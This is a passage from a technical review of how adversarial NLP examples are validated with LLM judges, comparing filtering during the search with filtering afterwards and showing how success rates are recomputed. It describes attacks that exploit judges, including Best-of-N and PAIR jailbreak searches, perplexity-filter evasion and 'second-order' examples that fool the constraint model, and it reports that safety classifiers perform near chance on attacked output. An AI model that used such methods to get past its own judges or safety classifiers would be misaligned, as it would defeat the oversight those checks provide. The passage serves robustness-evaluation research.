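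Both filters check whether an example kept its original meaning, not whether it kept its correct label, so they probably rejected some examples whose label hadn't changed. A researcher who only needs valid examples should ask the judge about the label instead.

### Strict similarity limits lose valid examples

Zhou and colleagues also compared AVLLM against similarity limits applied during the search, using MR, a dataset of short film reviews. They averaged the results of four attacks (A2T, BAE, PWWS and TextFooler) and used GPT-4 to confirm which successful examples had kept the original meaning.

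| Limit | Raw success | Success confirmed by GPT-4 | Share of successes confirmed | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own limits | 86.2% | 25.6% | 30% | 2.9 |
| USE similarity of at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 50% | 3.4 |
| USE similarity of at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 74% | 7.3 |
| BERTScore of at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 40% | 8.1 |
| AVLLM score of at least 2 | 74.1% | 27.1% | 37% | 26.7 |
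| AVLLM score of at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 72% | 34.1 |
| AVLLM score of at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 81% | 64.9 |

The strict USE limit produced a fairly clean but very small set of examples. The attacks found confirmed examples for only 3.5% of inputs under this limit, compared with 25.6% under their own limits. An AVLLM cut-off of 3 produced an almost equally clean set with about 11 times as many confirmed successes as the strict USE limit.

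The comparison favours AVLLM, because GPT-4 both supplied AVLLM's training scores and confirmed the results. An attack guided by AVLLM may have done well partly by finding examples that GPT-4 tends to score highly. This does not explain the losses under the strict USE limit, since neither USE nor the attacks' own limits were derived from GPT-4.

A post-generation filter could not have reached 37.8%, because even a perfect one could only keep the 25.6% that the attacks had already found. AVLLM reached the higher figure by steering the search towards better examples.

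This guidance increased the average time per successful example from 2.9 to 34.1 seconds, so generating a thousand takes about nine and a half hours instead of 48 minutes. Much of the extra time goes to scoring candidates that the attack then abandons. A post-generation filter scores only the finished examples, so it should add far less time.

### Checking a judge of reworded questions

The August 2026 paper on intrinsic hallucinations tests whether rewording a question can make a model give an answer that its source document doesn't support. A rewording counts as a success only if Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labels it equivalent to the original question. To check Gemini's labels, two people applied the same criteria to a random sample of 150 examples.

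The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance like Fleiss' kappa but compares only two judges at a time. The LLM judge scored 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, about the same as the 0.634 the annotators scored with each other. This is a good result for the judge, but the annotators' score also shows that people often disagree about what counts as the same question.

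The judge made mistakes in both directions. The first annotator rejected 18.5% of the rewordings that the judge accepted, and the second rejected 10.7%. The judge rejected 12.0% of the rewordings that the first annotator accepted and 19.4% of those that the second accepted. These errors partly cancel out, so the judge accepted about 8% more rewordings than the first annotator and about 10% fewer than the second. A filtered success rate could therefore be roughly right even though many of the individual decisions were wrong.

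The judge's errors matter more when an attack rarely produces valid examples. The published figures imply that the judge accepted 15% to 20% of the rewordings that an annotator considered not equivalent to the original. In one small test of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, every attack on Google's Gemma 3 1B succeeded before the equivalence check, but only 6.7% still counted afterwards. A judge with this error rate could have accepted that many even if none of the rewordings were valid. One of the paper's examples is a GCG attack that changed the quantity requested from "the total number of shares" to "the total number per share".

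### Mistakes shared with the victim model

Suppose an attack changes a word in a negative film review, and the victim model classifies the new version as positive even though people still consider it negative. If the LLM judge misinterprets the new word in the same way, it will reject the example for changing the meaning. Filtering then discards a real mistake by the victim model, making the model look more robust than it is.

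Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found this pattern in grammar tests. Each test item is a pair of sentences, one meant to be more acceptable. A model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Tang and Qu asked three recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to check the intended answers, and compared the models' decisions with those of native speakers of English and Quebec French. They then tested ten smaller open models on the same pairs.

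The main LLM judge rejected the intended answer to some pairs even though most people supported it. The open models' accuracy on these pairs was 18.9 percentage points lower than on the supported pairs that the judge accepted. Removing every pair the judge flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random. The filter disproportionately removed questions that people could answer and language models could not. In one French pair, 92% of native speakers chose the intended sentence, but all the LLM judges flagged the pair and only two of the ten models got it right.

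When the judges chose between the two English sentences, they agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer people didn't support, while a single person caught 47%. The judges could miss most of these bad pairs and still agree with people almost all the time because most pairs were good. When they rated each sentence separately, they caught 38% to 52% of the bad pairs but also flagged more good ones.

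Tang and Qu suspect that the judges and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but their study doesn't test this explanation. Their items were also not adversarial examples. The risk may be greater with those, because the attack has already selected texts that a language model gets wrong. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to people instead of deleting them. For an adversarial filter, this would take less work than having people read everything, and it could recover valid examples that the judge had misunderstood.

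Using the same model as judge and victim makes shared mistakes especially likely. In the August 2026 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was both the judge and one of the victims. The researchers checked whether it favoured its own answers when judging hallucinations, and found it agreed with people about as well on its own answers as on GPT-5 nano's. They did not run the same check on its equivalence decisions, which determine which rewordings the filter keeps.

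### Errors on attacked text

Chiang and Lee tested whether ChatGPT would rate adversarial examples as strictly as people do. They asked ChatGPT and three English teachers to rate 100 altered news headlines from each of three attacks, using a 1 to 5 scale for fluency and for how well each headline preserved the original meaning.

| Headlines | Fluency: teachers | Fluency: ChatGPT | Meaning: teachers | Meaning: ChatGPT |
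|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.55 | 4.32 | – | – |
| TextFooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT was stricter than the teachers on unaltered headlines but more generous in five of the six comparisons on altered ones. Chiang and Lee argue that absolute scores matter less than rankings, since a comparison is meaningful as long as the same judge rates every system. But a filter depends on absolute scores. A higher cut-off could correct for a judge that was equally generous to every attack, but ChatGPT's average score for meaning was 0.18 points above the teachers' for TextFooler and 0.69 above for BAE. A single cut-off would therefore probably favour BAE.

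Both the teachers and ChatGPT rated BAE's examples highest, yet BAE came last in the pilot study by Zhou and colleagues. The quality of an attack's examples evidently depends on the texts and settings, so researchers need to check the judge on their own data.

The ChatGPT results date from early 2023, but *YESciEval* (2025) found a similar weakness in a small open model, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that rated answers to scientific questions. Its ratings generally matched human judgement on ordinary answers but were too high on deliberately damaged ones. It sometimes scored answers on criteria it had made up.

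*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on a much larger set of attacked text. It concerns jailbreaking, so the judges classify the victim model's answers as harmful or not, rather than comparing altered inputs with originals. Their error rates therefore don't apply directly to a filter for adversarial examples.

The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. They tested four specialised safety judges on 2,746 of these, half of them harmful and half harmless. The judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the cut-off made little difference. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge gave a harmful answer a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not fix this, because sometimes almost all of them made the same mistake.

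This test was harder than everyday use because the researchers labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful. Near-random accuracy on these difficult cases doesn't mean that the judges are nearly random overall. But studies count flagged answers as successful attacks, so mistakes on them directly inflate the success rate.

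### Attacks that exploit the judge

An attack that makes many attempts can benefit from a judge's mistakes without trying to. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes random changes to the characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent. Among 100 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success is:

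1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The researchers corrected for false successes by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction does not account for real successes that the judge missed.

Other attacks use the judge's decisions to guide their search. In the August 2026 study, the PAIR attack has one language model propose rewordings and penalises it heavily whenever an LLM judge rejects one as not equivalent. This encourages the attacker to preserve the meaning, but a rewording that the judge wrongly accepts earns the same reward as a valid one. One question asked for the best description of a disease that causes tumours in Tasmanian devils. PAIR's version asked for the "specific, modern biological classification" of an organism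 that causes such tumours, which is arguably a different question.

An attack that uses AVLLM during its search could exploit AVLLM's mistakes in the same way. Scoring the finished examples with AVLLM again would not reveal this, because they have already passed. A judge that was not used in the search is a better final check, but Tang and Qu found that models from different companies share some blind spots. People should therefore read a sample of both the accepted and the rejected examples.

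## Rejecting examples during the search or afterwards

Researchers can apply the same test to candidates during the search instead of to finished examples afterwards. If a candidate fails, the attack can try another, which can greatly raise its success rate. When Zhou and colleagues ran TextFooler on short film reviews, it succeeded 16% of the time with an LLM judge filtering the finished examples and 58% of the time with the same judge inside the search.

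### How an attack stops too early

Most attacks stop as soon as they fool the victim model. When several replacements for a word change the model's answer, TextFooler (Jin et al.) keeps only the one that leaves the text most similar to the original sentence. A later filter can only accept or reject that text.

An invented example shows what this can miss. The original review is "The plot is dull", its correct label is negative, and the attack has four possible replacements for "dull".

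| Replacement | Sentence similarity | Victim model's answer | Label people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.96 | Negative | Negative |
| lively | 0.94 | Positive | Positive |
| slow | 0.92 | Negative | Negative |
| plodding | 0.89 | Positive | Negative |

Suppose an attack replaces one word in a negative sentence about a plot, and both "lively" and "plodding" change the model's answer to positive. The attack keeps "lively", which has the higher similarity score, and stops. A later validity filter rejects the example because "The plot is lively" really is positive, and the researchers record a failure. If the filter had run during the search, the attack could have rejected "lively" and succeeded with "plodding", which keeps the sentence negative.

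If the validity check runs during the search instead, the attack rejects "lively" before choosing between the two. "Plodding" is the only replacement left that changes the model's answer, so the attack returns it and the researchers record a valid success. The victim model would get "The plot is plodding" wrong in either case, but the researchers find this out only when the check runs during the search.

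Zhou and colleagues used AVLLM, the small judge they had trained on GPT-4's scores, during the search. AVLLM compares each candidate with the original before the attack tests it on the victim model. If the score is below the cut-off, the attack moves on to another candidate. One of their examples is a review that begins "This is the greatest movie ever". TextFooler alone changed "greatest" to "worst", which reverses the meaning, but with AVLLM in the search it chose "noblest".

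A researcher could also save every replacement that fools the model and filter them afterwards. That would recover "plodding" but would not help if the only valid example required changing a different word, because the attack would have stopped before reaching it.

### Why later filtering gives a lower bound

Suppose the rule, the inputs and the changes that the attack may make are all fixed. Call an input vulnerable if at least one permitted version of it both fools the victim model and passes the rule. Any finished example that passes the later filter is such a version, so its input must be vulnerable. But an input can also be vulnerable when its finished example fails, as "The plot is dull" was. Therefore:

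success rate after later filtering ≤ share of inputs that are vulnerable

For example, suppose an attack fools the model on 90 of 100 inputs and 16 of the 90 examples pass the filter. Then at least 16 inputs are vulnerable. The 74 rejected examples don't show whether the attack could have found others that pass for the same 74 inputs.

A search that applies the rule as it runs will normally find more vulnerable inputs than filtering afterwards, because it can continue after a rejection, though it won't find all of them. The success rate after later filtering is therefore normally a lower bound on what the attack could achieve under the rule. The bound applies only to that rule, so if the filter wrongly accepts invalid examples, fewer than 16 inputs may have a valid adversarial example.

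For the same reason, a low attack success rate after filtering that follows the search is weak evidence that a model is robust. The low rates Morris and colleagues found for their stricter version of TextFooler are stronger evidence, because that version applied its limits during the search.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* shows the same effect in recent work on language models. It tested the GCG attack with different lower limits on cosine similarity during the search, and an LLM judge then checked the results for equivalence. With limits from 0.75 to 0.95, nearly every attack succeeded before the check, but the judge rejected most of the results. A limit of 0.99 produced fewer successes before the check but the highest final success rates, at 20.0% for Gemma 3 1B and 16.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. The looser limits therefore gave lower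 final rates partly because they let the attack search among less similar texts.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a fluency filter almost completely blocked the strongest jailbreaking attack. But when the attack took the filter into account, it still succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without a filter.

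### When a search under the rule does worse

Applying a constraint during the search can sometimes yield fewer examples than filtering afterwards, because it also rejects intermediate texts. Suppose an attack changes "The jokes fall flat" to "The humour fall flat" and then to "The humour falls flat". The final sentence would pass a grammar filter, but a grammar check during the search would reject the first change, and an attack that changes one word at a time might never reach the second.

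A limit on queries to the victim model makes this more likely, because the attack may use up its queries before it finds another route. A low success rate from a constrained search can therefore result from a robust model, a poor search or a small query budget.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, measured how much the choice of search method matters when the constraints stay the same. In one test on short film reviews, a greedy search that ranks words the way TextFooler does fooled BERT 53.6% of the time, using about 59 queries per review. Beam search, which kept the eight most promising texts at each step instead of one, succeeded 81.2% of the time but used about 632 queries. Yoo and colleagues also found that on film and Yelp reviews, searches that rank words first do relatively well with few queries, but beam search overtakes them as the number of queries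 grows.

One remedy is to penalise a bad intermediate text instead of forbidding it. *R&R*, the attack by Xu and colleagues, combines similarity, fluency and the victim model's confidence into a single score. It always accepts a change that raises the score, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. It outperformed a version that accepted only improvements, which the researchers think got stuck at texts that no single change could improve.

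### The same judge in both places

The experiments by Zhou and colleagues allow a direct comparison between rejecting examples during the search and rejecting them afterwards. The table shows attack success rates against BERT on short (MR) and long (IMDB) film reviews when AVLLM accepted only examples that scored at least 3.

| Attack | MR: filtered afterwards | MR: judge in the search | IMDB: filtered afterwards | IMDB: judge in the search |
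|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 19.6% | 52.0% | 19.2% | 53.4% |
| BAE | 4.9% | 54.0% | 1.4% | 47.9% |
| PWWS | 18.4% | 45.0% | 20.6% | 47.9% |
| TextFooler | 16.0% | 58.0% | 19.2% | 52.1% |

Every attack did much better when the judge was part of the search. BAE gained the most on MR, moving from last place to second. BERT apparently gives BAE some replacements that AVLLM would accept, but BAE usually stops before finding one that also fools the victim model.

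The two MR columns appear to come from different samples. TextFooler's raw success rate was 93.9% in the first experiment and 90.0% in the second, and the other three attacks' raw rates also differ slightly. The percentages for filtering afterwards fit a sample of 163 correctly classified reviews, while those for filtering during the search are all whole numbers, as they would be with a sample of 100. TextFooler's gain of 42 percentage points is much too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't exactly measure the effect of filtering during the search instead of afterwards.

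The IMDB comparison is cleaner because the raw rates of all four attacks are identical in both experiments. But the sample was probably small. Although the paper mentions 1,000 test samples, almost all of these percentages fit a sample of 73 correctly classified reviews. BAE's rise from 1.4% to 47.9% would then be a rise from one successful attack to 35.

The IMDB results are also evidence that the searches were imperfect. When the cut-off was raised from 3 to 4, BAE's success rate rose to 57.5%. Any text that scores at least 4 also scores at least 3, so a perfect search could not do better under the stricter cut-off. BAE's search must have missed some acceptable texts at the lower cut-off, unless random variation in AVLLM's scores caused the difference. The difference would be only seven reviews in a sample of 73.

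### Searches that exploit the filter

An attack that uses a model as a constraint during its search has to satisfy both that model and the victim model. It can succeed because the victim makes a mistake, or because the constraint wrongly accepts a text whose correct answer has changed. Morris calls texts that fool the constraint "second-order adversarial examples". A limit on the number of changed characters can't produce this kind of error because the count is exact, but it is a poor measure of whether the meaning has changed.

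The risk of accepting an invalid text is greater during the search because the judge checks more candidates. As with repeated attempts in Best-of-N, each extra candidate is another chance for error, and the search stops at the first invalid text that fools both the judge and the target model.

GPT-4 rejected similar shares of the MR and SST-2 examples that the four attacks had found with an AVLLM cut-off of 3. The table gives averages across the attacks.

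| Dataset | Success according to AVLLM | Success confirmed by GPT-4 | Share of successes that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 52.3% | 37.8% | 28% |
| SST-2 | 61.8% | 42.5% | 31% |

Some of these rejections probably reflect ordinary disagreement between AVLLM and GPT-4 rather than attacks exploiting AVLLM, since the two models gave the same score only 66% of the time in a separate comparison. But GPT-4 also supplied AVLLM's training scores, so a more independent check might reject more examples.

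Some of the accepted texts are clearly poor. A Yelp reviewer wrote that a show "really wasn't worth seeing", and BAE with AVLLM changed this to "almost wasn't needed seeing". BAE's success rate on SST-2 rose from 2.2% with filtering after the search to 82.8% with AVLLM in the search. The paper reports GPT-4's decisions only as averages across the attacks, so it is unclear how much of this increase was real.

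The way a check is programmed can also help a search succeed. Hauser and colleagues point out that TextFooler compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original. Its similarity limit allows the sentence's vector to turn by up to 0.5 radians per step, so in the worst case the similarity to the original could fall to 0.54 after two changes and 0.07 after three.

Hauser and colleagues kept the same limit but compared every candidate with the original text. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Removing the sentence check had raised the rates only to 88.8% and 91.4%, so the original check had very little effect. Filtering finished texts after the attack would also catch those that had drifted too far from their originals, but the attack could no longer search for alternatives.

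But optimising an automatic score doesn't always make examples worse. The search in *R&R* rewards sentence similarity up to 0.95. On four of five datasets, human raters found its examples closer in meaning to the originals than those from two other attacks, TextFooler and CLARE. The exception was hate-speech tweets, where *R&R* averaged 3.59 out of 5, TextFooler 3.76 and CLARE 3.89.

### A final check that the search has not used

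Researchers who filter during the search should test the finished examples with a different filter and have people read a sample. They should report the success rate before and after this final check, so that readers can see how much the two filters disagree.

*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), which rewords claims to fool automated fact-checkers, shows why the final check needs to test something the search did not. During the search, automatic checks require the original and reworded claims to imply each other. The final check requires only that they not explicitly contradict each other, and it lowers the similarity threshold. This identifies more successful attacks, but a looser version of the same test can't catch invalid claims that the stricter one missed. People also judge whether the claims are readable, which is a new check, but a readable claim can still differ in meaning from the original.

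The final check also must not be used to choose the search's settings. On SST-2, GPT-4 confirmed successes on 26.1% of inputs with an AVLLM cut-off of 2, 42.5% with a cut-off of 3, and 33.2% with a cut-off of 4. A researcher who tried all three and published only the best would be fitting the search to GPT-4's judgements, including its mistakes. It would be safer to choose the cut-off on one set of inputs and report the results on another.

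An attack can't try again after the final check rejects an example, so the confirmed rate is again a lower bound on the success rate possible under that check. Filtering during the search can still raise that bound considerably. On SST-2, GPT-4 confirmed success on 42.5% of inputs when the attacks used AVLLM during the search, compared with 19.2% when they used only their own constraints.

### Choosing between the two

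| | Filtering afterwards | Rejecting during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How good were these examples? | How robust is the model against this attack under this rule? |
| Cost | One check per successful example | Many checks per input, and usually a longer search |
| Reproducibility | Anyone with the texts can repeat the filtering or change the cut-off | Others need the attack, victim model, filter and settings, and a new cut-off requires a new search |
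| Old published examples | Suitable, if the originals are available | Unsuitable, because the researcher has to attack the model again |

Human judges can be too expensive to use during the search. Against BERT on short film reviews, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries per review. About 20 of these ranked the words, and the remaining 145 or so tested candidates. BERT labelled 860 of every 1,000 reviews correctly, so people would have to judge about 125,000 candidates during the search, compared with 745 finished examples afterwards. With five judgements per text at the US$0.13 per judgement that Tonni and colleagues paid, that would cost about $81,000 instead of $484. The search would also have to pause while people judged the candidates.

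An LLM judge makes search-time checks practical, but the results are harder to reproduce. AVLLM's scores vary between runs, and a different score for one candidate can change which candidates the search tries next. When filtering happens after the search, a different score can change only whether that example is kept. Researchers can reduce the problem by turning off random sampling in the judge, or by saving every candidate with its score. They should also record the judge's exact version, since a company may change or withdraw a commercial model.

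Filtering afterwards is often the only option for old published examples, because the victim model or the attack's original settings may no longer be available. Researchers can use it to count how many of those examples meet a modern standard, but they have to run a new search to find out whether the model would resist an attack designed to meet that standard.

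## Recomputing and comparing success rates after filtering

Filtering adversarial examples after generation leaves fewer successes, so researchers have to recompute the attack's success rate. The new rate depends on how they treat the inputs whose examples the filter rejected.

### Formulas and denominators

The filtered attack success rate has the same denominator as the raw rate but counts only the successes that pass the filter:

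filtered attack success rate = (successful examples that pass the filter) ÷ (inputs answered correctly before the attack)

The filter rate is the share of raw successes that the filter removes:

filter rate = (successful examples that the filter rejects) ÷ (all successful examples)

Either rate can be worked out from the other:

filtered attack success rate = raw attack success rate × (1 − filter rate)

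Suppose a victim model answers 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly, an attack fools it on 810 of those, and a filter keeps 270 of the 810 adversarial examples and removes 540. The raw success rate is 810 ÷ 900, or 90%, and the filter rate is 540 ÷ 810, or 66.7%. These counts can produce three very different "success rates after filtering".

| Treatment of the 540 rejected examples | Calculation | Result |
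|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed attacks | 270 ÷ 900 | 30% |
| Remove their inputs from the denominator | 270 ÷ (900 − 540) | 75% |
| Replay only the surviving examples on the same model | 270 ÷ 270 | 100% |

Only the 30% follows the definition. The attack had a chance at all 900 inputs and produced an acceptable example for 270 of them.

The 75% figure excludes most of the inputs on which the attack did badly. Calculated this way, an attack that fools the model on every input scores 100% even if the filter rejects all but one of its examples. Excluding rejected cases can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a second attack fools the model on only 450 of the 900 inputs, but 360 of its examples pass the filter. Its filtered rate is 40%, higher than the first attack's 30%. With rejected cases excluded, its rate is 360 ÷ 810, or 44%, and it appears weaker than the first attack,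 which scores 75%.

The success rate on the original model is 100% by construction, because the researchers selected only examples that had fooled it. Testing those examples on a different model is more useful because it measures whether they transfer. But the resulting rate describes a selected set of texts, so it is not comparable with the success rate of an attack that starts from ordinary inputs.

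### Estimating the rate from a sample

If people do the filtering, judging all 810 examples may cost too much. They can judge a random sample of the successes instead, and the researchers can multiply the raw rate by the share that pass. If 66 of 200 sampled examples are valid, the estimate is:

0.90 × (66 ÷ 200) = 29.7%

The usual 95% interval for a share p in a sample of n is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

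Here p is 0.33 and n is 200, so the share of valid examples is between about 26.5% and 39.5%. Multiplying both ends by 0.90 gives a filtered success rate between about 24% and 36%. With only 50 judgements and about the same share valid, the interval for the filtered success rate would be roughly 18% to 41%. If two attacks both have rates near 30% and each estimate is based on 200 judgements, a gap of less than about eight percentage points could easily be due to chance.

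The formula is unreliable when almost no examples are valid. If none of the 200 pass, it gives an interval of zero width, even though up to 1.5% of the attack's successes could still be valid. Other methods, such as the Wilson interval, handle small shares better. None of these intervals account for judges misreading the examples.

Researchers can also use a human sample to correct an automatic filter. Suppose the filter accepts 270 of the 810 examples, and people then read 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. If they find 80 valid examples in the first group and 20 in the second, the estimated number of valid examples is:

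270 × 0.80 + 540 × 0.20 = 324

The attack succeeded on 324 of the 900 inputs, or 36%, compared with 30% according to the filter alone. Reading only the accepted examples would have given 216, or 24%, because it would have missed the valid examples that the filter rejected.

### A filter that reversed a ranking

*An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduces PromptAttack, which has a language model rewrite an input so that the same model will misclassify it. The attack uses nine kinds of change, three each for characters, words and whole sentences. The "few-shot ensemble" version gives the model five examples of each kind, tries all nine, and keeps the rewrite with the highest BERTScore among those that fool the model.

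The researchers compared PromptAttack with two existing sets of adversarial examples, *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE) and AdvGLUE++. A different team had built AdvGLUE++ by attacking open language models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. The target models were GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier, and the tasks included sentiment classification, duplicate question detection and natural language inference.

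The paper's filter takes an original text x and an altered text x̃:

g(x, x̃) = x + (x̃ − x) × 1[share of words changed ≤ τ₁ and BERTScore ≥ τ₂]

The bracket equals 1 if the altered text x̃ meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. The subtraction is only notation. The filter returns x̃ if it passes and the original x if it fails.

The success rate is the fraction of inputs the model first answered correctly for which it gets g(x, x̃) wrong. Replacing a rejected text with its original turns the attack into a failure, because the model has already answered the original correctly. The input stays in the denominator, so this is the 30% method from the invented example. This method assumes the model would answer the original the same way again, which may not be true if it samples its answers randomly.

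The table shows results for the few-shot ensemble version of PromptAttack against GPT-3.5. RTE is one of the inference tasks. The filter rates are calculated from the published success rates.

| Examples | Unfiltered success | Filtered success | Filter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE++, average | 39.23% | 6.64% | 83% |
| PromptAttack, average | 59.15% | 48.34% | 18% |
| AdvGLUE++, RTE | 51.78% | 4.17% | 92% |
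| PromptAttack, RTE | 43.39% | 36.12% | 17% |

PromptAttack has a higher average attack success rate than AdvGLUE++ with or without filtering, but filtering widens its lead from 20 percentage points to 42. On RTE, PromptAttack leads only after filtering. The claim in the paper's appendix that PromptAttack beats AdvGLUE++ even without the filter is therefore true of the averages and the other tasks, but not of RTE.

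The filter also reversed the ranking of two versions of PromptAttack. Against the smaller Llama 2 model, adding the five examples raised the unfiltered rate slightly, from 71.73% to 72.63%, but lowered the filtered rate from 50.82% to 40.08%. The model had copied the format of the examples and often produced two sentences joined by a meaningless arrow. The filter was right to reject these outputs, and the unfiltered rates alone would have favored the worse version.

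### Whether the settings favoured PromptAttack

The filter had different settings for different examples.

| Examples | Most words changed | Lowest BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | No limit | No limit |
| AdvGLUE++ | 15% | No limit |
| PromptAttack, character and word changes | 15% | 0.924 to 0.938, depending on the task |
| PromptAttack, sentence changes | No limit | 0.924 to 0.938, depending on the task |

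Xu and colleagues explain that AdvGLUE was already filtered, whereas AdvGLUE++ contained unfiltered changes to characters and words, so they applied AdvGLUE's 15% limit to AdvGLUE++. One setting worked against PromptAttack, since only its examples had to reach a minimum BERTScore. That minimum was the average score of AdvGLUE's examples, many of which would presumably have failed it.

The word limit accounts for the whole fall in AdvGLUE++'s attack success rate from 39.23% to 6.64%, and a third of PromptAttack's methods did not have to meet it. The limit is strict for short texts. Changing one word of a six-word sentence changes 17% of it, which already exceeds the limit, while a PromptAttack paraphrase could change every word if its BERTScore stayed high enough. The ensemble also picks its examples by BERTScore, the same score that the filter uses.

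The paper also reports a fairer test, which removed the word limit for every attack and plotted success rates against GPT-3.5 at a range of minimum BERTScores. PromptAttack was far ahead at high minimums. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it succeeded almost 48% of the time at a minimum of 0.95, compared with less than 10% for AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. On RTE, however, AdvGLUE++ was ahead at minimums of 0.85 and below. PromptAttack therefore had an advantage even under equal settings, though the unequal settings exaggerated it in some cases.

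The researchers call success rates without the filter "meaningless", and they print AdvGLUE++ examples whose meaning has clearly changed and whose BERTScores are below 0.85. They are right about such examples, but the filter may miss reversals of meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* reports a BERTScore of 0.96 for two sentences that call a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure". The filtered results show that PromptAttack's successful examples resemble their originals more closely than AdvGLUE++'s do. To find out which set has more valid examples, people would have to label a random sample of each.

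The number of attempts also differed. PromptAttack made nine attempts on GPT-3.5 itself, while the examples in AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ came from attacks on other models. With the five examples included, the nine kinds of change had average success rates between 7% and 17% when used alone, all below AdvGLUE's average of 25.51%. Much of the 48.34% therefore comes from trying nine changes and keeping the best.

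### The same problem with newer models

*From Insight to Exploit* reran PromptAttack on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with both of its filters turned off. PromptAttack succeeded at most 1.15% of the time on any of five datasets covering spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The paper's own main attack, DyDec, succeeded on 47% to 97% of inputs against GPT-4o. DyDec had to satisfy an LLM judge of similarity during its search, and it could revise each text for up to eight rounds.

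This time the unequal filters favoured the older attack, PromptAttack. Removing a filter can only add successes, so the missing filter can't explain PromptAttack's low success rates. Those rates suggest that small, unguided changes no longer work well on newer models, although the tasks also differed from the original ones.

DyDec's own rates are harder to interpret because, when the researchers read its examples, the altered hate speech and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive than the originals. In one case, DyDec replaced a sexist insult with "this person". A model that no longer classifies the tweet as hateful may be correct, yet the example counts towards DyDec's 97% success rate on hate speech. Having people label the examples might remove many of these successes, which the similarity judge let through.

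### Showing the whole range of cut-offs

A single cut-off may favor one attack. Researchers can avoid choosing one by applying the same filter to every attack and plotting the success rate after filtering at each possible cut-off. One attack may have the highest rate throughout. If the curves cross, as they did on RTE, the ranking depends on the cut-off, and readers can see where it changes.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, drew two such plots for three attacks on an English-to-French translation system. They counted an attack as successful if it at least halved the translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. One plot varied the minimum sentence similarity, and the other the number of added grammar errors allowed. TransFool, their own attack, had the highest success rate at every setting in both plots. This is much stronger evidence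 than a higher rate at one chosen cut-off, but it still depends on what the filter measures. In one TransFool example, "Oregon" became "Quebec". Even a correct translation of the new sentence would overlap less with the old reference, and a similarity filter may not remove such examples.

A curve like this needs only one set of finished examples and their scores. It cannot rise as the filter becomes stricter, because each step only removes examples. Curves made by rerunning the search at each cut-off can rise, as BAE's success rate did under a stricter AVLLM cut-off, so papers should say which kind they show.

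Average quality scores can mislead if they include failed attacks, because a failed attack may have barely changed the text. The TransFool study reports averages both for all outputs and for successful attacks alone.

| Attack | Success rate | Perplexity, all outputs | Perplexity, successes only | Similarity, all outputs | Similarity, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.38% | 182 | 230 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
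| kNN | 36.53% | 390 | 747 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Seq2Sick | 27.01% | 175 | 649 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Among successful examples, Seq2Sick's perplexity is nearly three times TransFool's, although Seq2Sick seems the most fluent of the three attacks when the average includes its many failures. The quality of the successful examples is what matters here, because a post-generation filter acts only on them.

### Comparing quality at equal success

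Another approach is to fix the success rate and compare the examples. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, tuned four attacks to lower a classifier's accuracy on short Yelp reviews to the same three ranges (80% to 90%, 70% to 80%, and 60% to 70%). They compared the examples on similarity, fluency and whether the sentiment had stayed the same. If two attacks have the same raw rate, the one with the larger share of valid examples has the higher filtered rate.

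In the middle range, TextFooler reduced an LSTM classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 73.6%, and its examples had a sentence-encoder similarity to the originals of 84.1 out of 100. The researchers' own attack reduced accuracy to 77.1% with a similarity of 74.6, and HotFlip reduced it to 75.3% with a similarity of 38.1. The three accuracies were only approximately matched, but TextFooler fooled the classifier most often and its examples still stayed closest to the originals.

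Human judges agreed that TextFooler's examples were the most similar and the most natural, but the researchers' new attack was best at preserving the sentiment. Filtering the same examples for similarity would therefore tend to favour TextFooler, while filtering them for validity would tend to favour the new attack.

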